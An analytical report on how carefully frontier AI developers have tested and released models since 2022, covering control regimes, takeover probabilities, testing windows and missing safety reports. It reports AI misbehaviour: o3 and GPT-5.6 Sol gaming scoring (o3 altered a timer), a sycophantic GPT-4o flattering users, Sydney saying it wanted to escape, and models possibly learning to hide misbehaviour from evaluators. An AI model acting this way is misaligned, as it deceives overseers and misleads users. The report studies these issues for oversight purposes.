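# What AI Developers' Conduct Since 2022 Shows About How Careful Future Developers Will Be

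## What a caution baseline is and what counts as evidence for one

A caution baseline is the level of care that someone assumes an AI developer will take if no new law, incident or campaign changes its behavior. The term applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe. Someone might use it to make a biological weapon, or it might escape human control because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers never intended.

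The risk from misaligned AI depends partly on how hard the technical problem is. It also depends on how long the developer tests, how it reacts to a bad result, and whether it will let a rival get ahead while it fixes something. Estimates of the risk run from about 1% to about 99%, as the AI-risk analyst Holden Karnofsky noted in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), and one reason for the spread is that nobody knows how seriously people will take the danger. Two forecasters can agree on every technical point and still reach very different estimates because they make different assumptions, often unstated, about whether a company will stop after a bad test result or ship anyway.

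Developers' conduct since 2022 can be used to check a caution baseline. They have released one model after another under heavy commercial pressure, and they have made public promises about safety and kept some of them. It is less clear whether this record can settle the disagreement about how careful future developers will be. That depends on how finely one divides developers into kinds, and on how much one can learn from a single act about which kind of developer took it.

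### Degrees of care

Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) gives a useful set of labels for how much effort a developer might put into keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies this problem.

The careful end of the range is what Shlegeris calls the "safety case" regime. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this report calls a developer "high-assurance" if it proceeds only when it can make one. By Shlegeris's standard, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries hard to subvert the safety measures. Suppose that escapes happen only when a model tries hard, and that the safety measures just meet the 5% bound. Then the overall chance stays under 1% only if the chance that the model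 tries hard is less than one in five. So even this strict standard relies on some evidence about how likely the model is to try, as well as on the strength of the safety measures.

Shlegeris doubts that competition will leave room for this much care, and expects something much riskier. A rushed reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to handle it carefully or to err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is in the same hurry, is bad at implementing safety measures, and doesn't want to put much effort into them. (The list also has a regime for existential war, in which a developer cares as much about beating an enemy as about keeping control of its AI. Nothing in the companies' peacetime conduct bears on that one.)

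The two rushed developers face the same pressure but differ in will and competence. They can look alike from outside for a long time, because both release early and both say that safety matters to them. This distinction is the hardest to draw from public evidence, and it makes a large difference to the forecasts.

### What the assumption does to the risk

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, describes plans ranging from a serious international effort down to almost nothing. Much of the difference between them is lead time, meaning how long the people in charge can spend on safety work before someone less careful overtakes them.

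| Plan | Who acts, and how | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally and slow development down | 10 years |
| B | The US government secures time for a focused safety effort | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company works with limited computing power | — |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | — |

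Greenblatt gave each plan a probability that AI systems take control from humans, with 7% for Plan A and 75% for Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reports the figure for Plan D as about 45%.

Plans A and B are mostly about governments. The developer's own caution decides between C, D and E, and the gap between D and E alone is 30 percentage points. In Plan D, as the CeSIA essay describes it, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and Plan E lacks even that. If Greenblatt is even roughly right, whether a company tolerates ten such people matters about as much as many technical breakthroughs would.

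These numbers are the judgement of one forecaster, Greenblatt, whose later estimate puts Plan A at about 19% and leaves Plan D at about 45%. That reduces the relative benefit of moving from D to A from roughly 84% to 58%. The gap between two plans is also not quite the same as the benefit of moving one company from one plan to the next, because signs of danger have probably been clearer in a world that reaches Plan A than in one that stays at Plan D, and the two worlds may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Still, the correction would have to be very large to make the developer's attitude irrelevant.

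The same essay calls Plan D roughly today's world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describing a race to superintelligence as the path the world is mostly still on. A more direct estimate of the baseline comes from a show of hands held by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies, how many months ahead of its rivals a company will be when it fully automates its own AI research, and how much of that lead it will give up for safety. The typical answer, Qubit reported in *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), was a lead of three months, with a third of it used to proceed more carefully.

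That makes one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, and people who attend a talk by Kokotajlo are probably more worried than their colleagues. But many of them work at the companies in question, and they expect less than even the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. Kokotajlo thinks the whole three months would be far too little. "Most things take more than three months," he said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), and building a mind that is smarter than its makers and shares their values is harder than most things.

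### How scenario writers set the dial

People who write detailed stories about the arrival of powerful AI have to choose a baseline for how careful developers will be, and they have chosen very different ones. The companies in Karnofsky's default story are roughly rushed reasonable developers. They test their systems because customers will not buy a product that insults them or gives false information. When they find a problem, they train the model until the problem goes away, and then they carry on racing. In the story, this ordinary diligence ends in catastrophe because it removes the failures that testers can see, and a clever enough model may learn to avoid getting caught. In one exchange, an executive points to a chart of falling incident numbers, and a colleague answers that the AIs could just be getting better at hiding.

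By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) explicitly assumes a high level of caution. It describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence until 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices" in this scenario, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, but in monitored data centres and under a ceiling on capabilities, so their own inclinations matter much less. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project gives something like this a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

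Other plans explicitly assume that the developer has good intentions. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for an imaginary company, Magma, whose sole objective is to minimise risks on the scale of an AI takeover. That is a sensible way to write a playbook. But a reader who uses the odds of success from such a plan in a forecast also adopts its most favourable assumption without noticing.

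Unlike these writers, who were telling stories, a forecaster has to defend a baseline, and some forecasters have changed their minds about theirs. Shlegeris, whom the CeSIA essay quotes, once thought that solving misalignment would take a brilliant insight. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 known and fairly easy measures would deal with much of the problem, but has "updated drastically downward" on how many of them companies will have the time or appetite to carry out. On this view, the technical outlook has improved, but the risk remains high because of how developers are likely to behave.

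### The paper trail

Outsiders cannot watch a developer make its decisions. They mostly see documents and release dates, and a few terms recur throughout the record.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers might give the model laboratory problems to solve or a computer network to break into, and measure how far it gets. This counts as pre-deployment testing if it happens before the public can use the model. The developer's own staff do most of it, and outside groups do some. Those groups include two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American CAISI, which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

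The developer then describes the results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Google and some others call it a "model card". A system card is most useful if it comes out with the model or earlier, before customers are exposed to any risks it describes. "Release" is ambiguous, because a developer may give a model to selected partners or its own staff months before general release, when any customer can use it.

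A safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a developer's present and future models to the safeguards they require. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Some frameworks have contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Outsiders can hold a developer to its framework because the framework is supposed to help with enforcement and let the company justify its actions transparently to others. Redwood Research says its playbook, by contrast, is "not meant to be enforceable" or to provide that kind of justification.

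Having such documents is a low bar, and their quality varies. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that the highest overall score the organisation SaferAI has given any company is 35%, for Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Ignorance can't explain the 24-point gap, since at least one competitor has worked out how to do each of the missing things. A caution baseline concerns the remaining explanations, which are cost, hurry and lack of interest.

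### How much one act proves

A late system card doesn't by itself show that a developer is careless, because careful developers sometimes miss deadlines too. How strongly it suggests carelessness depends on how much more often careless developers are late than careful ones.

The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Say that a careless developer would publish late 60% of the time and a careful one 20% of the time. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3. To update, one multiplies the odds one started with by the ratio:

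odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who started at even odds that the developer is careless should now put the odds at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Someone who trusted the developer more and started at 1 to 9 should now be at 3 to 9, or 25%. They still disagree after seeing the same evidence, which is one reason a single episode so rarely settles an argument about a company.

Punctuality is evidence too. On the same numbers a careless developer is on time 40% of the time and a careful one 80%, so a prompt report has a ratio of one half and takes even odds down to 1 to 2. Anyone who collects only the lapses will therefore end up too pessimistic, and anyone who reads only the companies' announcements will err the other way. (Combining many such observations brings in complications of its own, chiefly that they are rarely independent.)

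The ratio also depends on which developers we compare. A late report may distinguish a high-assurance developer from a rushed one fairly well. But if a rushed reasonable developer is late 50% of the time and a rushed unreasonable one is late 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2, so a late report barely helps to tell them apart. Distinguishing those two requires acts that one would be much more likely to take than the other.

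The best way to find acts that distinguish careful developers from careless ones is to look at what the developer gives up. If an act requires no sacrifice or benefits the developer commercially, every kind of developer will do it and the ratio will be close to 1. This is true of blog posts about the importance of safety, and of much real safety work. Developers have a commercial reason to fix failures that annoy customers, so those fixes reveal almost nothing about what a developer would do when a safeguard would drive customers away. Some observers in Karnofsky's story overlook this when they see chatbots become less offensive and more accurate and conclude that the market takes care of safety. Delaying a lucrative model by three months is better evidence, provided that safety was the reason. A company may also delay a model because it lacks the chips to run it, in which case it gives up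 nothing for safety.

Lapses, by contrast, are stronger evidence of carelessness when the skipped precaution would have taken little effort. Even a fairly conscientious company might, under pressure, skip a precaution that would have taken a year, but skipping one that would have taken an afternoon is harder to excuse.

The hazard also has to be serious. A careful developer may reasonably release a weak model with little testing, but doing the same with a model that could help someone make a pathogen is much stronger evidence of carelessness. Early cases are therefore hard to interpret, because a company that cut corners in 2023 could say, often with some justification, that its model could not do much harm.

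When the law requires a report, filing it mostly shows that the developer obeys the law. Suppose a legal duty cuts the rate of late reports to 10% among careless developers and 1% among careful ones. Careless developers are then about 0.9 times as likely as careful ones to report on time, so a punctual report is nearly worthless as evidence, but they are 10 times as likely to report late. Voluntary acts are better evidence of what a company does when left to itself, but they are becoming scarcer. European enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the CeSIA essay, and some American states have passed their own rules. A safety framework that a company adopted in 2023 is better evidence of its caution than one it adopts under a legal duty, even if the two are worded almost identically.

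## Testing time before release, from GPT-4 and Bing to o3

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023, and critics have compared the company's later models against that figure ever since. Testing time can indicate how careful a developer was, because rushed developers have less time to test, and companies and their outside testers sometimes publish the dates. However, figures such as "six months" and "one week" often describe different things, and the popular account of a steady decline from months to days is only partly right.

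### GPT-4's six months

The figure comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises. It fits what OpenAI published at the time. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to probe, attack and comment on GPT-4, according to a system card passage quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger compiled these timelines with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them, so dates that rest on them alone deserve a little caution. METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, also evaluated GPT-4 and dates its report 17 March 2023.

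OpenAI did not state how long each expert had access. Six months is the length of the whole effort, during which the company could find a problem, retrain the model and test it again. That figure can't be compared directly with a later report that a tester had "a week", which describes one group's time with one version.

OpenAI was also under little pressure to release GPT-4 for most of that period. When the testing began, it had no mass-market chatbot and little reason to fear that a rival would release a similar model first. After ChatGPT became a sensation in the winter of 2022, OpenAI had more to lose by waiting but still held GPT-4 back until March 2023, so those last few months are better evidence of caution than the first few.

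### Bing and the test in India

Some members of the public used GPT-4 earlier, through Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019 and its largest investor. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before their first release. In a statement prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) says the board's processes began in 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

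In April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India in 2022 without the board's clearance. The article, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test (Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, 2026). According to a passage of the article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, found out when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored."

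Microsoft had given a different impression for years. In February 2023 a spokesperson said that Sydney, the chatbot's code name, referred to a feature "based on earlier models" that the company began testing in India in late 2020 (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). In June 2024 Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told the New York Times that some people at the company thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article. Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India, and Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after the New Yorker's investigation.

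The 2023 statement could still be literally true. GPT-4 did not exist in late 2020, so the first tests must have used an older model, and a company can change the model behind a chat feature without renaming the feature. The spokesperson told reporters when the tests began but not which model Microsoft was running two years later.

The evidence that GPT-4 was tested in India in 2022 is good, since Microsoft now admits it, and the evidence that the review was missing is fairly good. Who at OpenAI knew is less clear. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test. The quoted passage supports a narrower claim, that Altman did not tell the board about the test.

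Sydney's faults were visible before the launch, whatever model it was using. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, posted on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude and had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor, and the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know what the bot was. Nobody has shown that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what other users saw three months later.

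Microsoft launched the new Bing to a limited set of users in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go more slowly, citing the risks of a model that needed more training, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The two partners were also competing with each other. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023).

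Within days the chatbot had told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine, and the story made the front page. Microsoft capped the number of exchanges, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. In its later summit statement, Microsoft listed this cap among the steps it had taken to manage risk, along with extensive red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before the preview. The red teaming may well have been thorough, but it didn't prevent the behavior Roose reported.

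Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable defense of a limited preview, but it is odd coming from Microsoft, which had already been running the chatbot outside the lab for two years. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases.

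The missing review in India is the most telling part of the episode, because the board and its procedure already existed and no law or rival made Microsoft skip the review. Reading its own complaints forum would have taken even less effort. On the other hand, the visible harm was some insulted users, and a company might have been stricter with a model it considered dangerous. The episode also shows more about Microsoft than about OpenAI, which seems to have urged caution and then gone along with its partner. An estimate of how careful a developer will be has to include the companies allowed to deploy its models, because the least careful of them may decide when the public gets access.

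### One week for GPT-4o

By May 2024 OpenAI had a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and a promise to the White House to test new models rigorously. GPT-4o, which it launched on 13 May, was the first big chance to apply the framework. Testers fitted the dangerous-capability evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, the Washington Post reported that July in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure to hurry. Before the tests began, the company had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. (Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, made a broader complaint about OpenAI's safety culture.)

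OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. Held added that OpenAI had done extensive internal and external testing and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing was "squeezed" and that testing this way was not best. The team member added, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

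The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the week was good enough. Several details make it look better than the headline does. The week covered only the last round of one kind of test. The team had begun dry runs a few weeks earlier and had lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that the evaluators could start as soon as the model was ready. According to the system card passage in miclchen's compilation, outside red teamers had been working on successive versions since early March, about two and a half months before launch.

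OpenAI also had a fallback. In April the preparedness team had agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because a bad result would not delay the launch, which made it easier to report one.

Testers may not need to test the final version of a model if they have examined a recent version and the results were well below the danger level. Careful testing of a nearly finished model can be more useful than rushed testing of the finished one. GPT-4o met the first condition, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version, but it is harder to judge whether the results left a wide margin. OpenAI announced that the model did not score above "medium" in any risk category, without giving the score in each. In the weeks after the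 launch, it published neither the scorecard it had promised in its framework nor the evaluations behind it. Employees expected the model to pass, and nothing since suggests they were wrong about its dangers.

But OpenAI had not chosen to rely on a margin. In its framework, the company said it would evaluate all its frontier models, including each time the effective computing power used in training doubled, and would deploy only those that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. The natural reading is that the released version had to pass, though other readings are possible. Under the framework, a new internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and advises the leadership. The team had to warn this group that it would have little time to analyze the results. A week may be enough to run a set of tests but not to think through an unexpected result.

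Planning the party early proves very little, since a company that expects to pass will do that whether or not it is conscientious. It matters more that leaders fixed the date first and the tests had to fit it. A high-assurance developer would fit the date to the tests, so GPT-4o's launch is good evidence that OpenAI was not one in 2024. It's much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI was a rushed reasonable developer or a rushed unreasonable one, though the dry runs and the fallback make "reasonable" somewhat more likely. Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, a promise that outsiders could check against its later launches.

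### "Days" for o3

On 11 April 2025, nine months after that promise, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. The sources said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors such as Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Five days after the report, it released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

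The complaints were about which models OpenAI tested as well as how long it tested them. OpenAI had said it would run specialised tests for misuse. These can involve fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model further on material such as biology data, to learn what a determined misuser could get out of it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier in 2025, mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no such result for newer models. A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions saved before training is finished, instead of the model it would release. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that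 the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

In the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini. METR reported three weeks. As quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had done the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple agent scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). METR expected that more effort would draw out better performance.

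Fifteen days is short, but METR had less time with OpenAI's previous models. The figures below come from miclchen's compilation, except the one for o3, which comes from OpenAI.

| OpenAI model | Release | Time METR had |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |

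METR is only one tester, but its access roughly doubled just as the press reported that testing was collapsing. The eight sources may still be right. They could have been describing other groups, internal teams or other recent models, and "days" fairly describes what METR got with o1-preview and GPT-4.5. But the table suggests that the access OpenAI gave METR was already low by September 2024, two months after Held's promise, and then partly recovered, rather than declining steadily.

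Anthropic has also given outside testers little time. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in a single week. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, seven days before launch, which Anthropic itself called fairly short notice. If the company with the strongest reputation for safety gives outsiders about a week, a one-week window is almost no help in telling careful frontier developers from careless ones, though it may still indicate how careful the industry is as a whole.

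### When less time means worse testing

Heidecke's defense is partly right, and a little arithmetic shows where. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. The chance that testers see it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

A team that reads 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of catching the problem, while an automated system that checks 30,000 has about a 95% chance and may need only an afternoon. More computing power can therefore largely make up for a short testing period if someone has already thought of the failure and software can recognise it.

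OpenAI ran automated evaluations of o3 throughout training and on intermediate versions, then a final automated sweep on the versions it was considering for launch. It also used a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer even unsafe requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. This partly answers the complaint about fine-tuning, though removing a model's refusals is not the same as training it on biology data. Two of the possible excuses for a short final round were therefore valid for o3, since OpenAI had automated much of the testing and had tested earlier versions.

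OpenAI's o3 did not have a wide safety margin, at least in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 fell below the "High" threshold, the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards. Yet the system card states that several evaluations showed OpenAI's models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross that threshold. On questions about the unwritten knowledge that laboratory work requires, every version of o3 and o4-mini that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD experts, but below 80%, the experts' consensus score. Another biology test was becoming too easy to be informative.

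OpenAI also says that its evaluations give a lower bound, because better prompting, more fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more. A few more weeks of testing could therefore change the conclusion when the lower bound is just below the threshold, but probably not when it is far below. o3 was further from the threshold in cyberattacks, since it could not complete either of two simulated break-ins unless the testers gave it part of the solution. In biology, though, OpenAI was shortening its tests at about the point where they were becoming most useful. It still had reasons to think the release was safe, because it had put significant safeguards in place without being required to, and the launch versions refused all the questions about the operational planning of a biological attack.

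Automated testing also depends on somebody having written the test, and a simple score can miss failures. When METR tested o3, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a piece of software, for example by altering the timer so that its program seemed implausibly fast. An automated system that relied on the timer would have recorded a success. METR found such cheating in roughly 1% of all attempts, and warned that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning.

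### The update that passed its tests

Nine days after launching o3, OpenAI finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The episode is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected examples, including one in which the chatbot praised a person for stopping their medication and speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

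Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users liked it. But some of the expert testers who talk with each model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that the behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on their impressions alone. It launched the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

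It is not clear that more testing time would have helped. OpenAI already had the warning when it made its decision, but it gave more weight to measures of user satisfaction, which are a poor way to detect excessive flattery. Relying on users' approval had probably also caused the problem. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

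OpenAI's account is candid, but it may understate the warning it received. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too keen to validate users and to keep conversations going, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were also more likely to return to the new version each day. If this is right, testers had identified the sycophancy, and the company overruled them in favor of a version that users returned to more often.

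OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although sycophancy was against its own guidelines for models. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Competition is a poor explanation for this kind of lapse, because the test was known, took fairly little effort and was already in use at a rival.

OpenAI's speed counts in its favor, since it reversed the update within about five days of starting the rollout. It also admitted the error plainly and promised to let personality, deception and reliability problems block future launches, even when the only evidence was a qualitative judgment. But reversing a chatbot update is easy, and angry users had given the company a commercial reason to do it. The version it restored, from late March, was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it for its gains in mathematics, science and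 coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They also report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The case also weakens the argument that testing of a final model can be short because earlier versions were tested. OpenAI changed only the last stages of training, after the model had acquired most of its abilities, yet users found that it behaved noticeably differently. Tests on an earlier version may therefore be a decent guide to what the final model can do, which is mostly what dangerous-capability evaluations measure, but a poor guide to how it will behave, which is what matters for misalignment.

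### Testing time in 2026

Outside testers still had little time in early 2026, although the models had become far more capable. According to miclchen's compilation, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, and its American counterpart had one week. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, received a first version on 24 January. It concluded that it would need new experiments that would take significant time, and it declined to give a formal assessment, so in this case less time did mean worse testing. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April.

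The EU's July 2025 code of practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. GPT-5's testing window is the only one in the compilation with exact dates that comes close. METR first received a version of the model exactly 20 business days before its release, although METR's work took three weeks.

Testing GPT-5.5 was difficult as much because the model changed as because time was short. In six hours, the British institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of prohibited requests. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the weakness, and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test that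 final version. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, added that the model might be perfectly safe, but that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. Here the argument about earlier versions supports the opposite conclusion, because the testers knew that the earlier version had failed.

By the summer, testers' access had become as important as their time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's unedited reasoning, information about incidents inside OpenAI and a version without the usual safeguards, which is far more than a week with an unfinished model. Yet METR could not measure the model's abilities reliably, and another month of the same tests would not have fixed this, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long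 the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a very wide range of error) if it threw out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI that improves itself, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. It also found some reassurance in the misbehavior, since a developer that catches and reports clumsy deception would probably catch worse. It will worry more if future models seem better behaved, because they may only have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testing just before release cannot show whether they have, because finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

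METR's work has moved in that direction. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports made in partnership with developers in 2025 and two so far in 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists two broader risk assessment exercises that each ran for weeks or months. But deeper access comes with limits on publication. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval to publish the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block any that depended on confidential information, and it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

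## Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, released without safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Both were among the most capable models in the world, and neither came with a system card. Critics accused both companies of neglecting safety. A missing card can result from three different failings. The company may not have tested the model, and so does not know how dangerous it is. It may have tested the model but withheld the results, so outsiders cannot check its judgment. Or it may intend to publish the results later, but let people use the model before then.

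Outsiders can't tell on release day which of these has happened. Failing to test is the most worrying sign of how careful future developers will be, because a developer that doesn't test never gets a bad result and so never has to decide whether to stop.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late reports

Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", although anyone could use it for free. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published one. Google also did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, though it had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British one.

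On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay. Doshi said that Google had already run safety tests, but that it used experimental releases to collect feedback from a limited group and would publish a model card when the model was ready for its full launch. That argument would be fair for a small trial, but TIME reported that Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users only days earlier, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

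Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Google published a longer technical report in late June, and in August it told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK's AI Security Institute. Google said it had given the institute the model only after the public release.

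When the first card came out, Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished testing before the release, or it might have finished and adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's own account fits the second explanation. If the results were ready, Google skipped an easy precaution, because writing up finished tests takes little effort. It would be worse if the report was late because the testing was late.

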